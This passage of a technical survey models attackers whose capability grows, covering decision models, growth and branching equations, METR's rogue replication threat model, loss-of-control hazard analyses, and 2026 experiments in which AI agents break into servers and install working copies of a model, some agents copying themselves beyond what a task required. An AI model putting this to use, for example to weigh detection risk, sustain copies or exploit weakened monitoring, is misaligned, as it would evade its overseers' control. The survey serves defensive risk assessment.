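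Other effort models take the attacker's skill as an input. *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2005) uses a component's known vulnerabilities and the attacker's skill level to calculate the expected time to break into it. After a successful break-in, an analyst could raise the skill level to shorten the expected time for the next component, but would have to decide how many levels to add.

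### Solving the example as a decision

Effort models describe how long an attacker takes, but they don't by themselves show whether the attacker should work on gaining capability first or go straight for the goal. An analyst can answer this by treating the attack as a Markov decision process, in which the attacker picks the action with the best expected outcome in each state.

Goel, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolutionary Defence of Active Directory Attack Graphs via GNN-Approximated Dynamic Programming*, do this for Active Directory, the Microsoft system that manages accounts and permissions on many company networks. Their attacker starts from one of several entry points and tries to reach the account that controls the whole network. Every connection it tries can succeed, fail or lead to detection. Success gives it a new foothold, failure closes that connection but leaves the others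 open, and detection ends the attack. The chance $f(s)$ of reaching the goal from state $s$ under the best strategy is

$$f(s) = \max_{a \in A(s)} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a) \, f(s')$$

where $A(s)$ is the set of actions open in state $s$. In their model, footholds open new connections, but the odds on each connection are the same whatever else the attacker holds. The equation works equally well when the odds depend on the state, as they do for D.

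The analyst solves it backwards, starting from the states closest to the goal.

| State of the agent | Best action | Chance of reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials and extra compute | D | 0.651 |
| Credentials, C failed | D | 0.1 |
| Credentials, C not yet tried | C | $0.4 \times 0.651 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.320$ |
| Outside machine | B | $0.5 \times 0.320 = 0.160$ |
| Start | A | $0.6 \times 0.160 = 0.096$ |

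In the third row, the agent compares 0.320 for trying C with 0.1 for going straight to D. Skipping C would give a success probability of $0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.03$ from the start, the same as in the attack tree, so gaining compute first makes success about three times as likely. An expert who pictured the agent correctly, or an analyst who copied the correct leaves, could reach the same 0.096 by multiplying conditional probabilities. Here the analyst supplies D's two values, and the calculation shows that the agent does better by trying C.

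Trying C has cost the agent nothing so far. Now suppose that each attempt at C ends the run with probability $d$, perhaps because a provider notices it and shuts the agent down, and that otherwise C succeeds or fails with the same odds as before. Trying C is then worth $(1 - d) \times 0.320$, and the agent should do it only if this exceeds 0.1:

$$d < 1 - \frac{0.1}{0.320} \approx 0.69$$

The agent should therefore accept a risk of detection of up to about 69 percent to obtain compute that it doesn't strictly need. With $d = 0.5$ it still tries C, and its overall chance falls to 0.048. Once $d$ is above 0.69, it skips C and its chance stays at 0.03, so improving detection at C any further doesn't help against this attacker, and the defender would do better to protect A, B or D.

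The timing of detection also matters. If the provider noticed only failed attempts, the agent should always try C, because trying it would be worth at least $0.4 \times 0.651 = 0.26$ even if every failure ended the run.

In this example, an agent that is already good at D has less reason to take the risk of collecting resources first. If one attempt at D succeeded half the time, at least one of ten attempts would almost certainly succeed, but the threshold for $d$ would fall to about 0.29. If one attempt in a hundred succeeded, the threshold would be about 0.77.

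### ADVISE: an attacker with preferences

The agent in this calculation looks ahead to the end of the attack and aims only to reach the goal. ADVISE ("adversary view security evaluation"), which LeMay and colleagues published in 2011, lets the analyst describe other kinds of attacker. An ADVISE model contains a graph of attack steps and a profile of the adversary. The profile gives the weights the adversary places on cost, payoff and the risk of detection. It also gives a planning horizon, the number of steps the adversary looks ahead when choosing its next move. A program then simulates the attack.

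The state in ADVISE lists the adversary's access, knowledge and achieved goals, and successful steps can add to all three. Skill belongs to the profile, which the analyst writes before the simulation, so the formal definition holds it fixed. This division is sensible for a human intruder in a short operation. For an AI actor, extra compute might belong on either side, because it could open new steps, as access does, or improve how well the agent performs the old ones, as skill does. An analyst could enter compute as a kind of access and make D easier for an adversary that has it, but would have to think of this when writing the steps.

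The planning horizon changes the result of the four-step example. An agent that has credentials and looks only one step ahead sees a 0.1 chance of reaching the goal through D and no chance through C alone. It chooses D, and its overall chance of reaching the goal is 0.03. If it looks two steps ahead, it sees that C raises D's chance of success, and its overall chance rises to 0.096. The benefit of a capability-building step depends on how far ahead the attacker plans as well as on the step itself. An analyst who gives the attacker a short horizon may dismiss C only because of that horizon.

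### Too many states

A state combines the values of all the variables, so each added yes-or-no variable doubles the number of possible states. The 229 facts in the model-checking test allow about $10^{69}$ combinations, although the attacker could reach only a tiny share of them. In the Active Directory model, each route can be untried, successful or failed, so 100 routes allow $3^{100}$ states, or about $5 \times 10^{47}$. Kordy and colleagues list this state explosion as a common problem of models based on general graphs.

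Goel and colleagues reduce the problem by merging chains of connections that offer no choice along the way and ignoring states the attacker can't reach. They then train a neural network to estimate the value of the remaining states. On the smallest of their three synthetic networks, this method came within 0.1 percent of the optimum. On the two larger ones, they report that it did better than other methods.

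The four-step example needs only a few states because only one gain changes the odds of a later step. An analyst can often keep a model small by tracking only a few gains that help with many steps, such as compute or money.

### Values nobody has measured

The formulas' results are only as accurate as the transition probabilities, most of which are not measured. Khakpour and Parker use scores from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates the severity of software flaws, as the likelihood that an attacker succeeds once the preconditions hold. The rates in the METF model also come from the analyst's judgement. Neither gives a value for how much easier a later step becomes after a particular gain, which matters most for an attacker whose capability grows.

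In the four-step example, that value is the chance of success at D with extra compute. If the ten attempts are not independent and the true chance is below 0.651, the conclusions change.

| Chance at D with extra compute | Chance of reaching the goal from the start | Detection risk above which C is not worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (compute doesn't help) | 0.030 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.042 | 0.29 |
| 0.4 | 0.066 | 0.55 |
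| 0.651 | 0.096 | 0.69 |

An evaluator who has tested D only with the initial compute can't tell which row applies, but can at least see from the stateful model which test is missing.

### Gains that the attacker can lose

Markov decision processes can represent losses, but this requires more states and more probabilities. Suppose there is an even chance that a provider takes back the extra compute before the agent can use it. The agent's chance of succeeding at D after a successful C is then the average of 0.651 and 0.1, and its chance of reaching the goal from the start falls from 0.096 to 0.063. The analyst now needs to know how quickly defenders react and, in a longer attack, whether the agent notices the loss and tries to replace what it lost.

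The closure can't represent a loss, so it sometimes wrongly reports that an agent can reach the goal. Suppose the credentials in the example work only once, and C and D both require them. The procedure never removes anything from the set, so it still reports that a level 3 agent can reach the goal. But if the agent uses its credentials on C, it has none left for D, and if it saves them for D, it stays at level 3, one level below what D requires. The pruned tree's verdict that the agent can't reach the goal would then be right, unless the agent could obtain new credentials.

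Both methods also need a fixed list of things the attacker can hold. Extra compute was a single item in the example. An analyst could replace it with ten amounts of compute, but if an agent keeps starting new copies of itself, there is no obvious largest amount at which to end the list.

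## Models of growth, feedback and replication

An analyst can model how fast an agent's compute, money or number of copies rises or falls, instead of listing every amount of compute it might hold. Such a model leaves out most of the individual steps of an attack, but it shows whether the attacker's gains will grow, level off or die out.

### Stocks, flows and loops

System dynamics, a modelling method that Jay Forrester set out in *Industrial Dynamics* (1961), uses stocks, flows and feedback loops. A stock is an accumulated quantity, such as the number of machines an agent controls. A flow is the rate at which something enters or leaves a stock. A feedback loop exists when the size of a stock affects its own flows, directly or through other quantities.

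Suppose an agent gains four machines a day, however many it holds, and defenders take back 20 percent of its machines each day. Its holdings level off at 20 machines, where it loses four a day. The loss creates a balancing loop, in which a larger stock causes a larger loss. Now suppose instead that each machine brings in 0.3 new machines a day. The gain then creates a reinforcing loop, in which a larger stock causes a larger gain. If defenders still take back 20 percent a day, the agent's holdings grow by 10 percent a day and double about once a week. If they took back 40 percent a day, its holdings would shrink towards zero.

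### An insider who grows bolder

An early application to attackers concerns employees who defraud their own organisation. Martinez-Moyano, Rich and colleagues (2006), in *Modeling the Emergence of Insider Threat Vulnerabilities*, used data on more than 200 discovered cases of malicious insider activity to build a simulation of long-term fraud. Before attacking, the insider commits "precursors", which are smaller acts that test whether anybody is watching. The model contains three reinforcing loops:

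- In the detection trap, an organisation that notices few precursors believes it is safe, invests less in security, and then notices even fewer.
- In the trust trap, managers who see no precursors trust their staff more, which also reduces investment in security.
- In unobserved emboldening, the insider learns from each undetected precursor that the risk of being caught is low, and tests the system further.

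A reinforcing loop can also help the defender. An organisation that detects many precursors invests more and then detects more.

In the main simulation, which covers about two years, the insider's estimate of its chance of success rises with each undetected precursor. Once the estimate passes a threshold, the insider stops testing and starts attacking. Meanwhile the defenders grow complacent and require stronger evidence before they act. They become more alert again when attacks begin, but this balancing response comes after the first losses.

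The insider's skill and access do not need to improve for any of this to happen. Security technology stays constant throughout the simulations, while the beliefs of the insider and the defenders change. An attack tree would leave out a precursor because the fraud doesn't logically require it, just as extra compute dropped out of the four-step example. The model also shows that the defenders' condition can belong in the state, because a later step may be easier for an attacker if nobody noticed the earlier ones.

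The simulation is weaker as evidence about how often this happens. Martinez-Moyano and colleagues chose the model's parameters to make the main run match the pattern in their cases, so the match is not an independent test. Their cases had also all been discovered, and insiders who were never caught may behave differently. In a later version, *A behavioral theory of insider-threat risks* (2008), they simulated the effects of closer attention to events, better judgement, better information and training.

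### The growth exponent

The simplest equation for a reinforcing loop is

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = k R^e$$

where $R$ is the amount of resources the attacker holds, $k$ sets the speed of growth, and $e$ is the growth exponent. If the attacker's resources double, its rate of gain is multiplied by $2^e$. Each unit of resources therefore gains at the rate $kR^{e-1}$, which falls as the attacker grows if $e$ is below 1, stays the same if $e$ equals 1, and rises if $e$ is above 1.

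When $e = 1$, growth is exponential:

$$R(t) = R_0 \exp(kt)$$

where $R_0$ is the starting amount. For any other $e$, the solution is

$$R(t) = \left[ R_0^{1-e} + (1-e)kt \right]^{1/(1-e)}$$

With $e$ below 1, the attacker keeps growing, but ever more slowly in percentage terms. With $e$ above 1, the term in brackets reaches zero after a finite time, and $R$ becomes infinite at

$$t^* = \frac{1}{(e-1)\,k\,R_0^{e-1}}$$

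No real attacker can hold infinite resources, so the equation must stop being accurate before $t^*$. Under this model, growth accelerates until something outside the equation limits it, such as the supply of hardware.

The table starts each attacker with one unit and uses $k = 0.1$ per day.

| Day | $e = 0.5$ | $e = 1$ | $e = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
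| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 60 | 16 | 403 | No finite value after day 20 |

After five days, the three attackers look nearly the same. An evaluator who watched an agent gather resources for a short time could easily fit the wrong exponent and make a forecast that is off by a factor of a hundred two weeks later.

It would be better to measure the rate of gain at two levels of resources. Suppose an agent with one unit of compute gains 0.1 units a day. If it gains 0.2 a day with four units, $e$ is 0.5, because the rate has doubled and $4^{0.5} = 2$. A gain of 0.4 a day would mean $e$ is 1, and 0.8 would mean 1.5. Even then, the exponent may not hold outside the measured range. An agent might use its first machines very productively and then run out of easy ways to get more.

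### Growth with a ceiling

Computer worms provide a case in which researchers could compare a growth equation with real data. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, analysed Code Red, a worm that spread among web servers in July 2001. They let $a$ be the share of vulnerable servers that the worm had already infected, and $K$ the number of servers that each infected server could infect per hour at the start. As the worm spreads, more of its attempts reach servers that it has already infected, so only a share $1 - a$ of the original rate remains:

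$$\frac{da}{dt} = K a (1 - a), \qquad a(t) = \frac{\exp(K(t - T))}{1 + \exp(K(t - T))}$$

This is the logistic equation, which also describes simple epidemics. $T$ is the time at which half of the vulnerable servers are infected. Growth is almost exponential when $a$ is close to zero and stops as $a$ approaches 1. In system dynamics terms, the infected servers form a reinforcing loop, and the shrinking supply of uninfected ones forms a balancing loop.

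Staniford and colleagues fitted the equation to hourly counts of the worm's probes at one site on 19 July, the day the fast version began to spread. They counted probes because the number of probes is proportional to the number of infected servers, whereas the number of distinct addresses seen at one site lags behind it. The fitted $K$ was about 1.8 per hour. At that rate, the number of infected servers doubles every 23 minutes in the early stage, and the worm spreads from 1 percent to 99 percent of its potential targets in about five hours. The worm was close to saturation when its code switched it off at midnight.

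The worm became active again on 1 August, with a fitted $K$ of about 0.7. Because its code was the same, the researchers inferred that administrators had fixed more than half of the vulnerable servers, leaving a little under 40 percent. Patching thus reduced the number of possible victims and slowed the worm, because each random probe was less likely to find one.

The fit is reasonable for such a simple equation, but the equation rests on strong assumptions. The number of vulnerable servers is fixed, every infected server spreads the worm equally fast, and no server recovers. An analyst can relax the last assumption by letting defenders clean up infected servers at a rate $\delta$ per hour, without making them immune:

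$$\frac{da}{dt} = K a (1 - a) - \delta a$$

The worm now spreads only if $K$ is larger than $\delta$, and infections level off at a fraction $1 - \delta / K$ of the vulnerable servers. With $K = 1.8$ and $\delta = 0.9$, that would be half of them. To stop the worm at the outset, defenders would have to clean up an infected server within 33 minutes on average, or within about 86 minutes at the August rate.

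Code Red's capability changed only with the number of its copies, because each copy used the same method throughout. If an AI actor learned during the attack, $K$ would change, and data from July would be a poor guide to August.

### Reproduction numbers and extinction

The equations so far treat the number of copies as a smooth quantity, which is misleading when there are only a few. A single copy either gets started or it doesn't. A branching process models this by letting each copy make $m$ attempts to create another copy before defenders remove it. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the reproduction number is the average number of new working copies:

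$$\mathcal{R} = mp$$

With ten attempts and a 0.2 chance of success, $\mathcal{R}$ is 2, and the expected number of copies doubles in each generation. But there is a $0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$ chance that the first copy leaves no successors at all. Later generations can fail as well. To find the total chance $q$ that the line dies out, note that each attempt must either fail, with probability $1 - p$, or produce a copy whose own line dies out, with probability $pq$:

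$$q = (1 - p + pq)^m$$

The smallest solution between 0 and 1 is the chance of extinction. For $m = 10$ and $p = 0.2$, it is about 0.16, so a line with a reproduction number of 2 still dies out about one time in six. Most of the lines that die out do so in the first generation. If two copies start independently, the chance that both lines die out is $0.16^2$, or about 2.5 percent.

When $\mathcal{R}$ is 1 or less, the line is certain to die out eventually, except in the artificial case where every copy produces exactly one successor. When $\mathcal{R}$ is above 1, the chance of extinction also depends on how much the number of successors varies.

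| Attempts per copy | Chance of success per attempt | Reproduction number | Chance that the line dies out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 100% |
| 20 | 0.1 | 2 | 18% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 2 | 16% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 9% |

The reproduction number does not measure how fast a line grows. A line that doubles every hour and one that doubles every month can have the same $\mathcal{R}$, but defenders have much longer to respond to the second.

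It also doesn't describe how far the attacker can spread. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models a network of AI agents in which a compromised agent can compromise its neighbours. If each compromise leads to two more on average, the largest connected group that an attack can reach contains about 80 percent of the agents. An attacker that starts inside this group reaches all of it, while one that starts at a random agent reaches about 64 percent of the network on average. Dividing the network into isolated blocks reduces the outbreak from a single starting point to about 40 percent of the network with two blocks and 5 percent with sixteen, even though the attack spreads just as well within a block. An attacker that starts in several blocks at once reaches correspondingly more of the network.

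These results all assume that attempts succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful when the copies are identical. Suppose a defence has a 0.2 chance of never stopping the agent and otherwise always stops it. The average number of successors in the first generation is still 2, because the agent has a 0.2 chance of making ten. But the line now dies out 80 percent of the time and grows tenfold in each generation the other 20 percent. An evaluator who reported only the average would miss both the higher chance of dying out and the much faster growth.

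### More copies or more skill

An attacker's total rate of gain is the number of copies multiplied by the gain per copy. If the attacker uses its resources $R$ only to make more copies, the number of copies is proportional to $R$ and the gain per copy is constant, so the growth exponent is 1. If copies compete for the same targets or repeat each other's work, the exponent falls below 1. The exponent can exceed 1 only if the attacker's resources also make each copy more productive. For example, if the gain per copy grows in proportion to $R^{0.5}$, the total grows in proportion to $R \times R^{0.5} = R^{1.5}$.

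Code Red is an example of wasted copies. An early version, released on 13 July 2001, had a fault that made every copy go through the same sequences of addresses, so additional copies reached no new servers. Staniford and colleagues describe its spread as linear, which corresponds to an exponent of 0. The version that fixed the fault spread across the internet within a day.

In the branching process, starting with ten copies instead of one leaves the reproduction number the same, though it makes extinction less likely if that number is above 1. If each copy has ten attempts and a 0.1 chance of success on each, the reproduction number is 1, and the population eventually dies out whether it begins with one copy or a hundred. Raising the chance of success to 0.2 raises the reproduction number to 2, and the descendants of a single copy then have an 84 percent chance of never dying out.

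More copies of an agent help least when a step is beyond the skill of all of them. In the four-step example, extra compute gave the agent either nine more attempts at the final step or one more level of skill, and the attempts help only if each has some chance of success. An evaluator therefore needs to know whether the agent can use more compute to raise its skill or only to make more attempts. Running more copies requires only enough hardware, while raising the skill of each copy requires something else, such as longer reasoning, better tools or further training, and may be possible only up to a point.

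### METR's rogue replication model

METR's rogue replication threat model, from November 2024, centres on a loop of this kind, in which copies of an AI agent bring in money, the money buys or rents hardware, and the hardware runs more copies. Harm comes from the size and persistence of the population, so assessing the threat requires determining whether the cycle can sustain itself.

An analyst can express this as a reproduction number. Let $w$ be what one copy earns per month, $c$ the monthly cost of its hardware, $F$ the cost of setting up another copy, and $L$ the number of months before someone shuts the copy down. If the agents reinvest everything, each copy produces on average

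$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{L\,(w - c)}{F}$$

further copies. The numbers in the next table are invented. They begin with a copy that earns \$1,500 a month, pays \$1,000 a month for hardware, needs \$1,000 to set up another copy, and lasts four months.

| Change | Reproduction number |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Copies earn 25% less | 0.5 |
| Hardware costs 25% less | 3 |
| Defenders shut copies down in half the time | 1 |

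A 25 percent fall in earnings cuts the reproduction number by three quarters, because most of the income goes on running costs. When the margin is thin, a modest error in the estimate of revenue or hardware costs can therefore change the prediction from growth to extinction. The time to shutdown matters more when the margin is wide.

The formula holds only while there is enough money and hardware for every copy. As the population grows, copies may saturate the market they earn from or attract more attention from the authorities, which would lower $w$ or $L$. The logistic equation represents this kind of ceiling. But a larger population might also support agents that specialise in avoiding shutdown, which would raise $L$ and push the exponent above 1.

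The four domains of RepliBench correspond to parts of the cycle. Obtaining resources affects $w$ and $c$, copying the weights and installing them affect $F$, and keeping a copy running affects $L$. But an evaluator has to make further assumptions to convert a success rate on a task into a monthly income or an average lifetime. Later experiments have measured some replication rates more directly.

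### Capability as a stock

In METR's cycle, defenders affect the attacker mainly by shutting copies down. The last chapter of the monograph by Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and the Federal Reserve Board, treats both sides as stocks. The attacker's capability $a$ grows as AI systems improve and the attacker invests. The defender's prevention $P$ is the work already done to remove or harden dangerous options, for example by revoking permissions. The two equations are

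$$\frac{da}{dt} = a\left(\mu \exp(-\theta P) - \delta\right), \qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = \pi - \xi a$$

Without prevention, the attacker's capability $a$ grows at the rate $\mu$ and decays at the rate $\delta$. Prevention $P$ slows the growth, because an attacker with fewer targets has less to gain, and $\theta$ sets how strongly. The defender adds prevention at the constant rate $\pi$, and the attacker reduces it by finding new dangerous options at the rate $\xi a$, which increases with capability. The rate of catastrophic harm is proportional to $a \exp(-\theta P)$.

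The equations have one point at which neither stock changes, and it is unstable. Capability is then $\pi/\xi$ and prevention is $\ln(\mu/\delta)/\theta$. With the monograph's illustrative values ($\mu = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$, $\theta = 1$, $\pi = 0.3$ and $\xi = 0.5$), these are 0.6 and 1.61. A border runs through this point. On one side of it, prevention grows faster than the attacker wears it away, capability decays, and the rate of harm falls towards zero. On the other side, prevention runs out and capability grows without limit. The equations and these values give the position of the border:

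| Prevention at the start | Attacker contained if its capability starts below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.39 |
| 1.61 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1.08 |

A defender who starts with no prevention would contain an attacker who starts with a capability of 0.1 but lose to one who starts at 0.2, although both attackers grow by the same rules. The attacker's starting capability therefore decides who wins in this model, whereas in the branching process it changed only the chance of early extinction.

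Nagaraj and Lee also compare prevention with detection. They assume that a detector has to keep pace with the attacker's capability, so its cost rises as the attacker improves. With a discount rate of 0.1 per period, which makes future costs count for less, the total cost of detection is 5 units against an attacker that doesn't improve and 50 against one whose capability grows at a rate of 0.09 per period. Removing a dangerous option costs 2 units in either case, because even a very capable attacker can't use an option that no longer exists. They caution that the two costs cover different benefits, since detection limits reversible harm and removal prevents one kind of irreversible harm.

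The monograph's conclusion that only prevention reduces catastrophic harm depends on its assumption that monitoring can't intercept an irreversible act in time. Because of this assumption, its equation for the rate of catastrophic harm has no term for detection. The assumption is plausible for the last step of an attack, but the agent in the four-step example first has to reach a machine, find credentials and perhaps obtain compute. A defender who notices any of these steps can stop the agent before the last one. In METR's cycle, detecting and shutting down copies directly lowers the reproduction number.

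The authors call their paper preliminary and use illustrative numbers, with no parameter calibrated to real attacks. They identify the growth rate of offensive capability as the main unknown. Their equation for capability has a growth exponent of 1 for a given level of prevention, and a different exponent would move the border. The model covers an attacker that improves over a long contest, perhaps because developers release better AI systems. An analyst would need other evidence to apply it to gains within a single attack.

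### Hazard analysis of failing control

The models so far describe the attacker. Systems-theoretic hazard analysis is a method for studying how the people and machines meant to keep a system safe can lose control of it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method from safety-critical industries. The paper describes a system as a control loop, in which a controller acts on a process and receives feedback about it. In its basic case, the controller is human and the process contains an AI system.

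The method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), looks for four kinds of unsafe control action. Applied to shutting down the agent in the four-step example, they are:

| Unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Failing to act when necessary | Operators leave the agent running because no alarm reaches them |
| Acting when unnecessary | Operators keep stopping a harmless agent and learn to ignore the alarm |
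| Acting at the wrong time | Operators shut the agent down after it has copied itself elsewhere |
| Acting for the wrong duration | Operators restart the agent before replacing the credentials it stole |

The analyst then looks for reasons why each of these could happen, which need not involve a broken part. For example, operators may receive a correct alarm and follow the correct procedure, yet act too late because the procedure takes an hour. Barrett and colleagues expect timing and duration to cause particular difficulty because AI systems can act much faster than people.

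According to the growth equations, a 30-minute delay in responding would mean about 2.5 times as many copies if they multiplied at Code Red's original rate. At the rate of the August outbreak, it would mean about 1.4 times as many.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, apply STPA and two related methods to an AI coding agent inside a company that develops AI. They based their description of a typical company on public documents, including developers' safety frameworks and reports. They considered assigning a probability to each step of a threat, as Murray and colleagues do for cyberattacks, but rejected this for loss of control because there is no established way to divide such an event into steps, no catastrophic case has happened yet, and tests of whether a system would try to escape control are still immature.

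The paper's STPA analysis identifies one hazard as safeguards that don't match the agent's actual capabilities. A fixed-attacker model has the same weakness if its analyst rates the agent once and never updates the rating. The paper also describes a shutdown command that arrives after the agent has produced harmful output, either because the signal took too long to reach the safety team or because the company's decision procedure took too long.

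To study how safeguards change in ordinary use, Carlucci and colleagues use the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which traces how normal variation in connected activities can add up to a dangerous result. They find four patterns:

- **Correlated drift.** Exceptions to the rules accumulate, staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and reviewers receive more code than they can check. Each change is reasonable by itself, but together they weaken all the safeguards at once.
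- **Model replacement.** The company installs a more capable model overnight, while its monitoring is still set for the previous one.
- **Codebase saturation.** The agent writes code, tests and documentation, which then become part of the standard against which people judge its later work. Any consistent bias in the agent enters the tests that should reveal it.
- **Anchored review.** A reviewer reads the agent's explanation together with the code, and tends to confirm what the agent says it did.

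The third pattern is a reinforcing loop, and correlated drift closely resembles the detection trap in the insider model. A rule that catches nothing may be useless or may be missing what it should catch, and either way staff have a reason to remove it. These changes can raise the agent's chance of success while its skill and resources stay the same. A stateful attack model could include them by recording how well each safeguard works, although the analysis gives no probabilities for such a model.

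The patterns are hypotheses about how companies might lose control, and Carlucci and colleagues say that only developers have the operational data to confirm them. The analysis relies on published descriptions of safeguards, although FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work. Carlucci and colleagues also used language models to suggest some of the candidate hazards and patterns, and don't claim the list is complete.

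FRAM is also limited for threat modelling because it assumes that variation comes from people and systems doing their best under imperfect conditions. An agent that deliberately exploited a weakened safeguard would break this assumption. STPA can describe such an agent as one possible cause of loss of control, but Barrett and colleagues leave systems that improve themselves or contain several AI agents for later work. Their analysis therefore doesn't yet cover an agent that copies itself, the case the growth models were built to represent.

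## What experiments show about AI agents that gain resources during an attack

The growth models depend on numbers that have to be measured, such as the chance that a copy of an agent produces another working copy, or how much further an agent gets with more compute. Several research groups published such numbers in 2026, nearly all from closed test networks. Each group measured a different part of the cycle in which an attacker uses what it gains to gain more.

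### How many attempts a copy needs

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research told an agent which server to break into and instructed it to set up a working copy of a language model there. Each server had one planted weakness and no defences. A run counted as a success only if the copied model answered requests.

The main tests used Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download), which copied its own files. In the first hop, the agent attacked from a machine the researchers had prepared. For the second hop, the researchers took a server that an agent had already set up and used the copy on it to attack a new server. The third hop repeated this from a copy made in the second.

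The break-even number of attempts is $1/p$, where $p$ is the success rate. If each copy makes $m = 1/p$ attempts, the reproduction number $mp$ equals 1. The table excludes runs in which the model refused the task. The ranges come from 95 percent confidence intervals for the success rates.

| Hop | Working copies | Success rate | Break-even attempts | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 of 47 runs | 19% | 5.2 | 3 to 10 |
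| 2 | 10 of 114 runs | 9% | 11.4 | 6 to 21 |
| 3 | 6 of 94 runs | 6% | 15.7 | 8 to 34 |

An analyst who tested only the first hop would overestimate the spread, because later copies do worse than the original. If every copy got ten attempts and the 19 percent rate held throughout, one agent would have about seven descendants in the third generation. With the measured rates, the average is 1.9 copies after the first hop, 1.7 after the second and 1.1 after the third. A fixed success rate would underestimate an attacker that grows more capable.

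The reason for the decline is less clear. The servers at each hop had different weaknesses, so either a harder server or a worse copy could have lowered the rate. The samples are also too small to show that the rate keeps falling, because the ranges for the second and third hops overlap almost entirely.

The agents gained full control of the server in 64 percent of first-hop runs, 94 percent of second-hop runs and 96 percent of third-hop runs, but most then failed to produce a working copy. Among the runs that gained full control, 30 percent ended with a working copy at the first hop, 9 percent at the second and 7 percent at the third. According to Air and colleagues, late failures usually happened because the model ran out of space in its context window or a file transfer took too long. Better software around the model might fix both problems and raise the success rates without any change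 to the model.

A replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so a copy could make sixteen attempts in a row in 8 to 16 hours if failed attempts take as long as successful ones. That is well under the median of ten days that, according to Air and colleagues, companies take to detect an intrusion. The supply of suitable targets is probably a tighter limit than time. A target needs a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs language models, with enough memory for the copy, and most servers on the internet lack one. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is likely finding servers that are suitable, reachable and vulnerable, but they did not test this. If only one server in a hundred met all three conditions, a copy would have to search about 1,600 servers to make sixteen attempts.

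In most later-hop runs, the researchers' software started the copy on its next attack. In a variant where the agent had to start its successor itself, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 2 of 32 runs (6 percent, though so few runs are compatible with any rate from about 2 to 20 percent). A newer, smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, ran a chain with no help after the first instruction and made three hops across machines in four countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Copies can therefore continue unaided, but one chain isn't enough to estimate a success rate.

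### Refusals and the number of attempts

Qwen3.5-122B refused the task in 77 of 124 runs at the first hop, none at the second, and 327 of 421 at the third. Counting refusals as failures raises the break-even number from about 5 to 14 at the first hop and from about 16 to 70 at the third.

The right figure depends on whether a person or the agent itself initiates the attack. A person who uses an open-weight model for an attack can choose a version that doesn't refuse, and Air and colleagues found the refusals inconsistent anyway, so the lower figures suit that case. When an agent acts on its own initiative, each refusal means one fewer attempt, so the number of attempts $m$ depends partly on what the agent is inclined to do.

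Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied this inclination directly in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*. They gave agents based on 21 models access to a group of machines and asked them to keep a service running, in some cases under threat of termination. Nobody told the agents to replicate, but they could do the job by starting more copies of themselves. More than half of the agents showed a pronounced tendency to copy themselves without restraint.

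In the task with changing demand, agents based on Qwen-2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both copied themselves in all ten trials, so a test of capability would give them the same score. But the Qwen agent made more copies than the task required in every trial, while the Claude agent never did. However, both agents already had permission to use the machines, so the study can't show whether an agent that makes too many copies could also break into new machines to run them on.

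### A copy weaker than its parent

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate in the experiments by Air and colleagues, at 81 percent, but it was not copying itself. Its developer, Anthropic, does not release its files, so the researchers had it install Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeded in only 19 percent of attempts against the same server. The break-even number of 1.2 attempts that the 81 percent rate might suggest is therefore too low.

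The difference affects how far the agents spread. Suppose every agent gets five attempts and every hop after the first succeeds as often as Qwen's second hop did. Each Qwen copy then leaves 0.44 successors on average. A line that starts from Opus 4.6 begins with about four copies and produces about seven in total before it dies out, while a line that starts from Qwen produces fewer than two. Starting from the stronger model gives the line more initial copies but doesn't change how many successors each copy leaves on average.

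The parent could also keep installing copies for as long as its developer served it. It would add them at a steady rate, because the copies would not install further copies themselves.

Success rates rose sharply between model generations. Opus 4, released in May 2025, produced a working copy in 6 percent of runs, Opus 4.5 in 16 percent, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in 81 percent. All three almost always took control of the server, so the improvement came from the copying step. Among the smaller open-weight models, Qwen3.6-27B reached 33 percent when copying itself, which lowers its break-even number at the first hop to three. Stronger models have appeared since, so the break-even numbers in the table are better read as results for one model than as a limit.

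### Wider reach with the same compute

A reproduction number estimated from separate attempts leaves out what happens when many copies work in one network. Guan and colleagues measured this by testing their worm on a network of 33 virtual machines that could all reach one another. They planted at least one weakness in each machine and installed no active defences. In each of 15 seven-day runs, a single agent started on a machine outside this group, using an open-weight model small enough to run on one GPU.

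The worm took full control of 23.1 machines on average and started a copy of itself on 20.4 of them, or 62 percent of the network. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations. Copying succeeded on 88 percent of the machines the worm controlled, partly because the researchers had built tools for it.

Guan and colleagues report that 44 percent of attempts to take control of a machine succeeded. Success ranged from all 15 attempts on the easiest machine to 1 of 54 on the hardest. The paper's counts for individual machines add up to 337 successes in 996 attempts, or 34 percent, so the average depends on which attempts the researchers include.

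The number of copies grew at a steady rate at first, then more slowly because the worm had already infected the easy machines and different copies kept trying the same hard ones. The four hardest machines accounted for 22 percent of all attempts but 3 percent of the successes. The logistic equation for Code Red leaves out this effect because it treats all machines as equally vulnerable.

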